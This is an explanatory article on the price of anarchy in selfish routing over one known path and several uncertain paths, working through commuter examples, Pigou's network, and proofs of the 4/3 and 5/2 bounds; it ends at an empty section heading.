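# The price of anarchy in selfish routing over one safe path and several uncertain paths

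## What is selfish routing over one safe path and several uncertain paths?

In selfish routing, people share a network and each chooses the path that is quickest for them. Road traffic is the usual example. Another is data crossing the Internet, which also has no central authority. Economists and computer scientists study selfish routing because it often leads to a higher total travel time than a coordinated plan would. The price of anarchy is the total travel time under selfish routing divided by the lowest total that any plan could achieve.

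Much of the theory assumes that users know how long each path will take, but on real roads they often do not. A growing body of work therefore studies the choice between one path whose condition everyone knows and several whose conditions change at random. Users learn the condition of a changing path only when someone drives down it.

### The network

Take a commuter who drives every morning from a suburb to an office in the city. The ring road is dependable: for a given amount of traffic it always takes the same time. Several roads over the hills can be much faster, but on some mornings they have black ice, an accident or roadworks, and the commuter cannot see this from home. The ring road is the safe path. The hill roads are the uncertain paths, and *m* stands for how many there are. (Papers also write "deterministic" for safe, and "risky" or "stochastic" for uncertain.)

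In the usual model, an uncertain path is in either a good or a bad condition. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the chance of a change from one period to the next is at most one half, which makes yesterday's condition a useful guide to today's. A lane closure that lasts several days fits this assumption well.

The paths run in parallel, meaning that they join the same origin to the same destination and share no stretch of road. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) gives two reasons for studying such networks. They show competition between routes without the complications of overlap, and they are a fair approximation of many real decisions, such as choosing between a highway and an arterial road. The best-known example of those complications is Braess's paradox. In the version in Roughgarden's *Routing Games*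 (2007), adding a link that takes no time to travel raises every driver's travel time from 1.5 to 2.

### Users, costs and equilibrium

Atomic users are finite in number, and each sends one indivisible trip down one path, so each noticeably slows the others. Nonatomic users form a continuum, and no single user affects any travel time. The choice between atomic and nonatomic users matters once users can learn. In the model of Meigs and colleagues, drivers are atomic and look ahead, so each considers what they would learn from a trip down the uncertain road that could help on later trips.

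A travel-time function c(x) is the time each user spends on a path when x users take it. Theorists normally assume that it is never negative and never falls as x rises. Together, the x users on a path spend x·c(x), and the total cost is the sum of these products over all paths. For an uncertain path, c(x) is the expected time over its good and bad conditions. When users face the same choice every period, the total also includes discounted future costs.

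An equilibrium is a division of users among paths in which no single user gains by switching. With nonatomic users, this means all paths in use take the same time and no unused path is quicker. An atomic user adds to the load on the path they switch to, so they compare the current time on their own path with c(x+1) on the other.

Suppose ten commuters choose between the ring road and a single hill road. The ring road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every driver on it. The hill road takes 21 minutes on average, plus one minute per driver. In equilibrium, eight take the ring road and two take the hill road, and all ten expect to spend 23 minutes. Anyone who switched would expect to spend 24. Li and Duan (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, give the general rule for two such paths. The number of users on the uncertain path is half of all users, plus half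 of what is left after subtracting the uncertain path's average empty travel time from the safe path's (here 5 + (15 − 21)/2 = 2). Nobody takes a path that is slower when empty than the other path is with everyone on it. With more uncertain paths, users spread out until the expected travel time is the same on every path in use.

The ten commuters spend 230 minutes in total. A planner, an imagined coordinator who assigns paths to minimise this total, could cut it to 226 by moving one driver from the ring road to the hill road. That driver and the two already on the hill road would each spend a minute more, but the seven still on the ring road would each save a minute.

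No driver makes this move unprompted, because the gain goes to other people. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. When a user joins a path that already has x users, the total cost rises by

c(x+1) + x·[c(x+1) − c(x)].

The term c(x+1) is the newcomer's own travel time. The rest is the delay the newcomer adds to everyone else's trips, which a selfish user ignores. The eighth driver on the ring road adds a total of seven minutes to the other drivers' trips, but would add only two on the hill road. For nonatomic users, the corresponding sum is c(x) + x·c′(x), where c′ is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic.

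In *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis quantify the resulting error for a continuum of drivers and two routes on which congestion grows in proportion to traffic. If drivers know the condition of both routes and choose for themselves, the difference in traffic between the routes is exactly twice what it should be. Selfish drivers are right to favour the better route, but too many of them take it.

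### Two users, two paths

The smallest case that shows a loss has two users and appears in Feige's (2024) lecture notes, *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*. Path A costs each user 2, however many take it. Path B costs each user the number of users on it, so a user alone incurs a cost of 1 and two users incur a cost of 2 each.

If both users take B, each has a travel time of 2, for a total of 4. This is an equilibrium because A also takes 2, so neither gains by switching. If one user takes each path, the travel times are 2 on A and 1 on B, for a total of 3. This is also an equilibrium, since the user on A would still take 2 after moving to B, and the user on B would take longer on A. If both take A, the total is again 4, but either could halve their travel time by moving to B, so this is not an equilibrium. The lowest possible total is 3 and the worst equilibrium has a total of 4. Their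 ratio, 4/3, is also a general bound when all travel times are known.

The externality accounts for the whole difference. When one user is on B, A and B look equally good to the other, at 2 each. But only joining B makes the first user worse off, by 1.

The example depends on a tie, which a small change in the cost of A breaks. If A costs slightly more than 2, the user on A switches to B, and the division with total 4 is the only equilibrium. If A costs slightly less than 2, one of the two users on B moves to A and the loss disappears.

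### Why there is always an equilibrium

These routing games are congestion games, in which a player's cost depends only on which resources the player uses and how many others use them. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium, a stable outcome in which every player makes a definite choice. Many other games have no stable outcome unless the players randomise.

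The proof assigns a number, called the potential, to every division of users among the paths. The potential is the sum, over all paths, of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(x), where x is the number of users on the path. When one user moves from a path with x users to another with y users, the potential loses the old path's term c(x) and gains the new path's term c(y+1), so it changes by exactly as much as that user's travel time. Every switch that benefits the person switching therefore lowers the potential. A finite number of users can divide in only finitely many ways, so the potential cannot keep falling forever. The switching must eventually stop at a division where no user can gain by moving, which is an equilibrium.

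In the two-user example, the potential is 1 + 2 = 3 when both take B, 2 + 1 = 3 when they split, and 2 + 2 = 4 when both take A. The first two outcomes are equilibria with the same potential, but their total travel times are 4 and 3. When a user switches paths, the potential changes by the change in that user's own travel time and leaves out the delay to others, so selfish switching can stop at a division with a higher total travel time than necessary.

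Roughgarden points out that the proof needs no assumption about the shape of the travel-time functions. It therefore covers expected travel times on uncertain paths if all users hold the same beliefs about them. The proof does require users of equal size. Roughgarden gives a network with overlapping routes and two users, one sending twice as much traffic as the other, in which at least one user always wants to switch. With nonatomic users, an equilibrium always exists, and all equilibria have the same total cost. Atomic users can have equilibria with different total costs, as the pair on A and B can, so the definition of the price of anarchy has to specify the worst one.

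### What "safe" means

A safe path is one whose condition everybody knows, though it can still be congested. The literature has at least three versions of it.

The simplest safe path has a constant travel time. Li, Courcoubetis and Duan (2018), in *Recommending Paths*, pair such a path with one that alternates between a fast and a slow state, for instance because of the weather. In Li and Duan (2024), many users choose at once, and the safe path's travel time is a fixed time plus the number of users on it, like the ring road above. Meigs and colleagues use a similar model, but the constant amount each user adds need not be one.

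In *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025), at most one user arrives per period. The path's travel time shrinks by a constant factor α each period as earlier traffic clears, and rises by a fixed amount Δℓ whenever a user takes the path.

| Travel time on the safe path | Whom an extra user delays | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Nobody | *Recommending Paths* |
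| Fixed time plus number of users | Users on the path in the same period | Li and Duan (2024) |
| Next time = α × present time, plus Δℓ if a user has just taken the path | Users in later periods | Li and Duan (2025) |

The values that Li and Duan (2025) use in a simulation illustrate the version with a memory, which is the least familiar. With α = 0.6, Δℓ = 2 and a present travel time of 10, a user who takes the safe path spends 10 on it and leaves a travel time of 0.6 × 10 + 2 = 8 for the next period, compared with 6 if the user had stayed away. The user who caused the extra 2 bears none of it. The excess fades to 1.2 in the following period and to 0.72 in the one after. If somebody takes the safe path in every period, its travel time settles at Δℓ/(1 − α), which is 5 with these values.

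Uncertain paths in that model follow the same rule, except that the factor is random. In the simulation it is 0.2 in good condition and 1.2 in bad condition, so a travel time of 10 on an unused path drops to 2 or rises to 12. The path's condition therefore determines whether a jam clears or grows. In the model by Meigs and colleagues, the condition instead determines how strongly drivers on the uncertain road slow one another at that moment.

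Because of these differences, a large price of anarchy in the model with memory, where one person's trip can burden many later travelers, does not imply a large one in a model where all delay ends with the period.

### Crowding and missing information

Selfish routing over such a network can lose time to crowding, because users ignore the delay they add, and to missing information, because they choose without knowing which uncertain paths are good. The example of the ten commuters shows both losses. Suppose the hill road is equally likely to take 11 or 31 minutes on a given morning, an average of 21, before the extra minute per driver. The expected totals are then as follows.

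| | Drivers choose for themselves | A planner assigns paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the hill road's condition | 230 | 226 |
| Everybody knows it before leaving | 215 | 213 |

When drivers know the condition, seven of them take the hill road on a good morning, and each of the ten spends 18 minutes. On a bad morning they all stay on the ring road and spend 25. In the table, selfish routing adds four minutes to the planner's result when drivers don't know the condition and two when they do. Not knowing the condition adds 15 minutes when drivers choose for themselves and 13 under a planner.

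Information does not always help selfish drivers. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis find that in their model, where both routes carry traffic in every condition, drivers do no better on average when they all know the condition than when none of them do. The commuters gain from information because none of them take the hill road on bad mornings.

The table also does not show where the knowledge would come from. In Meigs and colleagues' model, even the planner learns the state of the uncertain road only if at least one driver takes it. Navigation services such as Waze and Google Maps also depend on their users' trips. A driver on an uncertain path therefore slows others who share the road but also produces a report that later drivers can use. Ignoring the delay leads selfish users to take a path too often, while ignoring the report's value leads them to take it too rarely.

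*Recommending Paths* isolates the second error. In its model, traffic doesn't affect travel time on either path, so crowding does no harm, but selfish users still try the uncertain path too rarely. When traffic does affect travel times, both errors occur. Li and Duan (2025) prove that selfish users take an uncertain path too rarely when it is probably bad and too often when it is probably good.

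## How is the price of anarchy defined when some travel times are uncertain?

The ten commuters spend a total of 230 minutes under selfish routing and 226 under the best plan, a ratio of about 1.02. The price of anarchy is the largest such ratio over all the cases a model allows, not just this pair of roads. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this measure in *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999) for users who share parallel links, and called it the "coordination ratio". They renamed it the price of anarchy in the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009).

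An instance G is a definite set of paths, travel-time functions and users. Its price of anarchy is

PoA(G) = (highest total cost of any equilibrium of G) / (lowest total cost of any plan for G).

The price of anarchy of a model is the largest value of PoA(G) over all its instances, or the least upper bound if no instance reaches it. The definition takes the worst case twice, first over the equilibria of each instance and then over the instances.

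Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured outcomes by the expected load on the busiest link, while later work on routing mostly uses the sum of everyone's travel times. Their definition carries over to total travel time, but their numerical results do not. Computer scientists already used similar ratios to measure the loss when programs lack information about the future or computing power. The new ratio measured the loss when users lack coordination. On a network with uncertain paths, users lack both coordination and information, so the definition has to specify how much of the loss from missing information to count.

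### Lower and upper bounds

Theorists look for bounds on the price of anarchy because they can't check every instance. A single bad instance is enough for a lower bound. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used two identical links and two users with one unit of traffic each, who each choose a link by tossing a fair coin. This is an equilibrium, since neither user gains by changing the odds. Half the time both users pick the same link, which carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1, so the expected maximum load is 3/2. A planner would give each user a separate link, for a maximum load of 1, so the price of anarchy is at least 3/2.

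An upper bound requires a proof that covers all instances. For two identical links, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the ratio never exceeds 3/2, regardless of the number of users or how much traffic each one sends. If each user sends traffic w and ends up on the busier link with probability q, where w and q can differ between users, the expected load on that link is the sum of q·w over all users.

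- In equilibrium, a user shares a link, on average, with at most half of everyone else's traffic. Otherwise the user would switch.
- Two users can both be on the busier link only if they chose the same link. Together with the first step, this means that if one user has probability q, the traffic-weighted average probability of the others is at most 3/2 − q.
- If no user's q exceeds 3/4, the expected load is at most 3/4 of all traffic. The planner's busier link carries at least half of all traffic, so the ratio is at most 3/2.
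- If some user's q does exceed 3/4, the second step keeps the others' probabilities low enough for the same bound to hold, because the planner's busier link must also carry at least that user's traffic.

The two bounds are equal, so 3/2 is the exact value, and theorists call the bound tight. For *m* identical links, the 1999 paper left a gap between a lower bound that grows like log m / log log m and one from above that grows like √(m log m). In *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) closed this gap and showed that the ratio grows like log m / log log log m when the links' speeds may differ.

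A lower bound without a matching upper bound doesn't show how much higher the price of anarchy can get. It also doesn't show how common the bad instances are.

### The best equilibrium and the average one

The price of stability is the total cost of the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the two-user example, the worst equilibrium puts both users on path B and has a total cost of 4. The best puts one user on each path and has a total cost of 3, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. The ten commuters have only one equilibrium, so both measures equal 1.02. The price of stability is useful when somebody can suggest a default. *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (2015) gives the example of a network designer who proposes a route to every user. The best equilibrium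 is then the best proposal that selfish users would follow.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) defines another option, an average price of anarchy, in which an equilibrium counts for more if a learning process reaches it from more starting points. Suppose each of the two users starts with some probability of taking A, with all pairs of probabilities equally likely, and gradually shifts towards the path with the lower expected cost. Under the replicator dynamic, a standard model of such learning, one user ends up always taking B. The other keeps some probability of taking A, which averages one half over all starting points. The average total is therefore 3.5, and the average price of anarchy is 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

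Both users settle on B only if they start with exactly equal probabilities. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. In the congestion games used to prove bounds tight, the worst equilibria in which nobody randomises are unstable, and learning users almost never reach them.

Their other objection is to the ratio itself, which changes when the same constant is added to every path's cost. Adding 10 to the cost of both A and B, as if the two paths began with the same stretch of road, changes no user's choice. Selfish routing still wastes 1 unit, but the totals become 24 and 23, so the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.04. Subtracting 0.9 from both original costs instead raises the ratio to 1.83. Piliouras and colleagues prove that such shifts can make the price of anarchy arbitrarily large, even in games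 with two users and costs that stay positive and rise with use. A ratio close to 1 on a long commute can therefore represent as many lost minutes as a much larger ratio on a short one. Averaging over equilibria does not fix this problem, and it requires an assumption about how users learn.

### How much the planner knows

If users set out without knowing the condition of a path, "the lowest possible total cost" is ambiguous, because the planner might know only the odds, as the users do, or might see the true conditions before assigning users to paths.

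Suppose the safe path always takes 1 unit of time, while the uncertain path takes 0 with probability 1 − p and 1/p with probability p, so it also takes 1 on average. Traffic slows neither path. Users who know only these probabilities average 1 on either path. A planner who knows only the probabilities can do no better, so the price of anarchy relative to this planner is 1. A planner who sees the actual travel times uses the uncertain path when it takes 0 and the safe path otherwise, for an average of p. Relative to this planner, the price of anarchy is 1/p. If p is 1/100, the price of anarchy is therefore 1 or 100, depending on which planner is used for comparison.

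The ratio of 100 comes entirely from the value of knowing the path's condition, not from selfishness. No user delays another, and an altruistic user with the same information would also have a travel time of 1. In general, the ratio against an informed planner equals the ratio against an uninformed planner multiplied by the ratio of the uninformed planner's total travel time to the informed planner's. For the ten commuters, this product is 230/226 × 226/213, or about 1.02 × 1.06.

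| Comparison | Costs of 0 or 1/p | Ten commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed users against an uninformed planner | 1 | 230/226 ≈ 1.02 |
| Uninformed users against an informed planner | 1/p | 230/213 ≈ 1.08 |
| Informed users against an informed planner | 1 | 215/213 ≈ 1.01 |

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, chose a planner who knows no more than the users, which they considered the fairer comparison. The later version of their work, *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games*, calls this the ordinary planner and adds a prophet planner, who learns which users will travel before choosing their paths. In their model, the travel-time functions are known, but who travels is uncertain. Each user makes the trip with some probability, independently of the others, and picks a path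 without knowing who else will travel.

They illustrate the difference with two users who each travel with probability q. The travel time on path B equals the number of users on it, and path A takes 1 + q. Both users choosing B is an equilibrium, because a traveller expects a travel time of 1 + q on either path. The ordinary planner assigns one user to each path in advance. If the user assigned to B stays at home, the other still takes the slower path A. The prophet would move that lone traveller to B. With q = 1/2, the expected total travel time is 1.5 in equilibrium, 1.25 for the ordinary planner and 1.125 for the prophet. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.2 against the ordinary planner and 1.33 against the prophet. For general q, these ratios are (2 + 2q)/(2 + q) and (2 + 2q)/(2 + q²).

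Cominetti and colleagues also derive tight bounds for all congestion games with affine costs, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users. The bounds depend on q, the highest probability with which any user travels. Against the ordinary planner, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 when q is no more than 1/4. The bound then rises, and from about q = 0.38 it equals 1 + q + q²/(1 + q), which reaches 5/2 at q = 1, when everyone is certain to travel. Against the prophet, the bound starts at 2 and also rises to 5/2. The two bounds must agree at q = 1 because the ordinary planner then also knows who will travel.

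Even the prophet's advantage is limited in that model, whereas it is unlimited in the example with costs of 0 or 1/p. Independence helps explain the contrast. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (2012) shows that a standard way of proving bounds for known costs also works for a large class of games with private information. Cominetti and colleagues note that the bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games still holds if users' private information is independent. If it is correlated, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large even with linear costs, a result that *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) credits to Roughgarden. Theorems about independent private information do not cover uncertain paths, because a condition such as ice on a hill road affects everyone who takes it.

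### The discounted ratio

Li and Duan (2022), in *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing*, compare selfish routing with routing by a planner who learns path conditions from users' reports. One user arrives per period, and each trip lengthens later travel times on the same path. The planner knows only what a navigation platform can work out from past trips: the expected travel time on every path and the hazard belief for every uncertain path. The hazard belief is the probability, given all reports so far, that the path is now in bad condition. Unlike a selfish user, the planner will send a user down a slower path if the resulting report is worth the delay.

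Costs in the next period count for ρ times as much as costs now, where the discount factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. Let L stand for the current expected travel times, x for the hazard beliefs, and L′ and x′ for their values one period later. Under myopic routing, each user takes the path with the lowest expected time ℓ for their own trip, and the total cost is

C_myopic(L, x) = ℓ + ρ · E[C_myopic(L′, x′)],

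where E denotes an expected value. The planner's best policy picks the path i that minimises the present and future costs together:

C_best(L, x) = minimum over i of { ℓ_i + ρ · E[C_best(L′, x′)] }.

The price of anarchy is the maximum of C_myopic / C_best. Li and Duan take this maximum over the starting travel times and beliefs, the congestion coefficients, the chances that a path's condition changes, the delay each user adds and the reliability of the reports. They hold ρ fixed, so their bounds depend on it.

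A repeated version of the earlier example shows where this planner stands between the ignorant and the informed one. Let one user arrive per period, and let the uncertain path stay in the same condition for ever. Users take the safe path in case of a tie, as in Li and Duan's model. Nobody ever tries the uncertain path, and the discounted total is 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, or 1/(1 − ρ). The planner sends the first user down the uncertain path, at an expected cost of 1. Every later user takes whichever path is better, at an average cost of p. The planner's total is 1 + ρp/(1 − ρ), and the ratio is

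1/(1 − ρ + ρp).

With ρ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, this is about 9.2. The ratio would be 1 against a planner who never learned anything and 100 against one who knew the condition from the start. As p shrinks, the ratio approaches 1/(1 − ρ), which is also the lower bound that Li and Duan prove for their model. (If a user arrives in each period only with probability λ, Li and Duan (2025) put it at 1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)).)

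Li and Duan also report an average inefficiency ratio, which is the expected cost of myopic routing divided by the expected cost of the best policy. They calculate it for parameters they choose. In 50 long simulated runs with two uncertain paths, the ratio exceeded 10. It averages over the random conditions on one network, so it still depends on which network is chosen.

The numerator of the discounted ratio is the cost of myopic routing, a behavioural rule that prescribes a path in every situation, including ties, so there is no need to search for a worst equilibrium. The rule is still an equilibrium if each user makes only one trip. Such users have no use for a report and bear none of the delay they cause later users, so the quickest path is their best choice whatever later users do. The same is true when many users choose at once, as in Li and Duan's model, where a group arrives in each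 period and myopic routing means that each group reaches the equilibrium for its own trip. It is also true of returning users if they give no weight to the future.

Returning users who care about later trips may behave differently, like the forward-looking drivers in Meigs and colleagues' model. Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, study a continuum of such users, who return every period and minimise their own discounted costs. When the uncertain path looks so slow that all myopic users would avoid it, a tiny share of far-sighted users still explores it in equilibrium, provided that the resulting report lowers a user's long-run cost. Even so, Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy can approach infinity, because users still ignore how their choices affect other users' costs and knowledge.

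## How inefficient is selfish routing when all travel times are known?

Suppose every travel time is known and consists of a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic. Selfish users on parallel paths then spend at most a third more time in total than under the best plan. If trips are indivisible and routes overlap, the total can reach 2.5 times that of the best plan. If travel times can instead rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic, this ratio has no limit.

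### Pigou's network

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A continuum of users, with total traffic 1, chooses between two parallel paths. One path always takes an hour, so it is the simplest kind of safe path. The other takes x hours when it carries an amount x of the traffic.

The congestible path never takes more than an hour, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and the total travel time is 1. If a planner keeps a fraction x of the users on that path and sends the rest down the constant path, the total is x·x + (1 − x)·1. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half of the users then spend half an hour and the others still spend an hour, so nobody is worse off. The price of anarchy of this network is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3.

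Adding a little traffic to the congestible path raises total travel time at a rate of 2x, including the delay to others. The planner therefore stops adding traffic when 2x reaches 1, the travel time on the constant path, while selfish users keep joining until x reaches 1.

### Why the ratio cannot exceed 4/3

Roughgarden and Tardos first proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, and that this bound can be reached, for nonatomic users and affine travel times on any network. *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* (Hoefer, 2019) presents a shorter proof by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses. Let each path have travel time c(x) = ax + b when its traffic is x, where a and b are nonnegative. For each path, let f be its traffic in equilibrium and g its traffic under some other plan. Let C(f) and C(g) be the total travel times.

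Imagine freezing every travel time at its equilibrium value. All paths in use take the same time and no other path is quicker, so at these frozen times no reassignment of users could lower the total:

C(f) = Σ f·c(f) ≤ Σ g·c(f).

Theorists call this a variational inequality. Its right-hand side charges the other plan for the wrong travel times, c(f) instead of c(g). Correcting for this gives

Σ g·c(f) = C(g) + Σ g·[c(f) − c(g)].

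On a path where g is at least f, the correction g·[c(f) − c(g)] is zero or negative. On a path where g is smaller, it equals a·g·(f − g). For a given f, this is largest when g is half of f, so it is at most a·f²/4. Since b is not negative, a·f² is no more than f·c(f), and the correction is at most a quarter of what users spend on that path in equilibrium. Adding up the paths,

C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4,

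and therefore C(f) ≤ (4/3)·C(g). In Pigou's network, with the planner's division as g, each of these inequalities is an equality. The bound is therefore tight.

### Why two paths are enough

The correction term also explains why Pigou's small network is as inefficient as any large one. Suppose f users are on a path, and a planner moves f − g of them to a parallel path that always takes c(f), the current travel time. Those who move lose nothing. Each of the g users who stay saves c(f) − c(g), so the total saving is g·[c(f) − c(g)], which is the correction term in the proof. The proof therefore limits the waste on each path of a network to what a planner could save if that path had a parallel alternative with constant travel time.

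The argument also works for other travel-time functions. Let β be the largest share of the total travel time at equilibrium that a planner could save in such a two-path network, given the functions the model allows. The price of anarchy on any network is then at most 1/(1 − β). For affine functions, β is 1/4.

Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that two parallel paths suffice for the worst case if the model allows constant travel times and if x·c(x), the total travel time of x units of traffic on a road, is convex for every function c it allows. (Convexity means that each additional bit of traffic adds at least as much to the total as the last.) Under these conditions, more paths, shared stretches of road and several destinations cannot raise the worst-case inefficiency for nonatomic users.

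If the model has no constant functions, the worst case may need many parallel paths in place of the constant one, each with little traffic and a travel time of c(f) when empty. The loss depends on the fixed part of the travel time. If every path has a travel time of the form ax, selfish users equalise ax across paths and a planner equalises 2ax. Both divide the traffic in the same way, so the ratio is 1.

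### Steep travel times

Now let the congestible path in Pigou's network take x^d hours instead of x. Everyone still takes it in equilibrium, so the total travel time is 1. The planner minimizes the total by putting an amount (d + 1)^(−1/d) of traffic on this path, which reduces it to 1 − d·(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d).

| d | Traffic the planner leaves on the congestible path | Lowest total | Price of anarchy |
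|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

With d = 100, the planner can cut most users' travel time from an hour to about 36 seconds by moving fewer than 5% of users to the constant path, but no user has a reason to be among those moved. The ratio grows without limit, roughly like d/ln d, and Roughgarden showed that these values are exact for polynomials of degree up to d with nonnegative coefficients. The row for d = 4 matters most for roads, because traffic engineers commonly use travel times of the form a + b·x⁴.

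Queues also make travel times rise steeply as traffic approaches capacity. In a standard queueing model, the delay on a link with capacity u and traffic x is 1/(u − x). If total traffic is at most R and every link has capacity at least u, where u > R, Roughgarden's bound is [1 + √(u/(u − R))]/2. This is 1.5 when R is 75% of u and 5.5 when R is 99% of u.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, however steep the travel-time functions are, the total travel time of selfish users is never more than the best plan would need for twice as much traffic. On parallel paths, let L be the common travel time in equilibrium and r the amount of traffic, so that the selfish total is r·L. If travel times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, any plan for 2r would have a total travel time of at least 2r·L. Fixing the times overstates the plan's total on each path by at most f·c(f), where f is the path's equilibrium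 traffic and c(f) its travel time. These overstatements add up to at most r·L, so the plan's true total is at least r·L. If capacity determines the delay, doubling the capacity of every road would therefore help at least as much as perfect coordination.

All of these bounds assume that users have settled into an equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that some common learning rules never settle if users react strongly to recent delays. Suppose all users switch back and forth together between two identical paths with travel time x^d. The total travel time is 1 in every period, while an even split would make it (1/2)^d, so the ratio is 2^d, which is 2 for d = 1 and 16 for d = 4.

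### Indivisible trips

For atomic users, the network does affect the price of anarchy. In *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005) proved that the largest price of anarchy over all networks is exactly 5/2 when users are of equal size and travel times are affine. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently proved the same result that year.

The proof resembles the one for 4/3. Routes may now consist of several links. For each link, let x be the number of users on it in equilibrium and y the number under the best plan. No user gains by switching to the route that the plan would give them, and a user who did switch would meet at most x + 1 users, including themselves, on each link of that route. Adding this up over all users gives

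Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x + 1).

The right-hand side has x + 1 where the variational inequality has only the equilibrium traffic, because an atomic user's own arrival slows the link. For whole numbers that are not negative,

y·(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·x².

With affine travel times, the equilibrium total is therefore at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of itself, so it is at most 5/2 of the best total. The argument needs x and y to be whole numbers, because the inequality fails when x = 1.5 and y = 1.

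Theorists call this kind of proof a smoothness argument. If the corresponding inequality holds with factors λ and μ for every pair of outcomes, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). The bound also covers equilibria in which users randomise, and it covers the average result of learning if, in hindsight, no user could have done noticeably better by always taking the same route.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias constructed a three-user game that attains 5/2. There are six links, h1 to h3 and g1 to g3, and each takes as many minutes to cross as it has users. User 1 can take h1 and g1, or h2, h3 and g2. The other users have the same options, with the link numbers shifted cyclically by one place for user 2 and two places for user 3.

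- If all three take their two-link option, each is alone on both links and spends 2 minutes, for a total of 6.
- If all three take their three-link option, every h-link has two users and every g-link has one. Each user spends 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes, for a total of 15.

The second outcome is an equilibrium. If user 1 switched to h1 and g1, they would be the third user on h1 and the second on g1, and would still spend 5 minutes. The ratio is 15/6, or 5/2. But Piliouras and colleagues point out that no outcome of this game has a higher potential than the bad equilibrium, so no series of switches that benefit the users making them could lead to it.

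Awerbuch and colleagues show that the bound rises further, to about 2.618, if users may differ in size. When travel times are polynomials of degree *d*, the bound grows at least as fast as d^(d/2), far faster than the d/ln d for nonatomic users. The guarantee about doubling the traffic also fails, and no other fixed multiple works for all polynomials.

Requiring b to be nonnegative rules out the downward shifts in cost that can make the ratio arbitrarily large, but it also rules out some realistic cases. Piliouras and colleagues describe a shared machine that needs 1 second for each task and 1 second to reset between tasks. It finishes x tasks in 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive and increasing for one or more tasks but has b = −1.

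### Why parallel paths help

On parallel paths, atomic users of equal size do no worse than nonatomic ones. Lücking and colleagues proved the bound of 4/3 for travel times proportional to traffic. Fotakis (2008), in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, credits them and proves a bound for a wider class of networks and all nondecreasing travel times. This bound is 1/(1 − β), the same as for nonatomic users, so the ratios in the table above also apply. The two users with paths A and B attain the ratio of 4/3, so that bound is tight.

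This smaller bound relies on parallel paths not overlapping. A shared origin and destination is not enough, since *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) shows that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 5/2 even if all users choose from the same set of routes through a network.

We can see why by turning an equilibrium into the best plan, moving users one at a time from paths with too many users to paths with too few. A given path has x users in equilibrium and y in the best plan.

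If x is larger than y, then x − y users must leave the path, each of whom spends c(x) in equilibrium. If x is smaller than y, then y − x users must arrive. In equilibrium, nobody would gain by being the next user on that path, so c(x + 1) is at least the equilibrium travel time on any path that users leave. Because users come in whole numbers, y is at least x + 1, so the best plan's travel time on the path, c(y), is at least c(x + 1). The best plan's cost therefore already includes the extra delay that a newcomer causes themselves, which raised the general bound to 5/2.

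This leaves the correction y·[c(x) − c(y)] on paths with too many users. For affine travel times, it is at most a quarter of x·c(x), as before, so the ratio is again at most 4/3.

This argument fails when routes overlap because a user cannot reach an underused link without also passing through overused ones. In the three-user game, switching to the two-link option would make user 1 the third user on h1, which only one user takes in the best plan. The best plan's travel times do not include the delay from such crowding, but users stay on their current routes to avoid it.

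Fotakis's result extends to networks in which every path has at least one link that no other path uses, if they are built by adding single links in series and joining networks in parallel. It does not extend much further. He gives an example with three pairs of parallel links in series and a single direct link that bypasses them all. Each of the six paired links takes as many minutes as it has users, and the direct link takes five minutes per user. The best plan for three users sends one down the direct link and spreads the other two over the pairs, for a total of 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 minutes. In one equilibrium, however, all three use the pairs and overlap so that each spends 5 minutes, for a total of 15. The ratio 15/11 is about 1.36, slightly more than 4/3.

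### The effect of the amount of traffic

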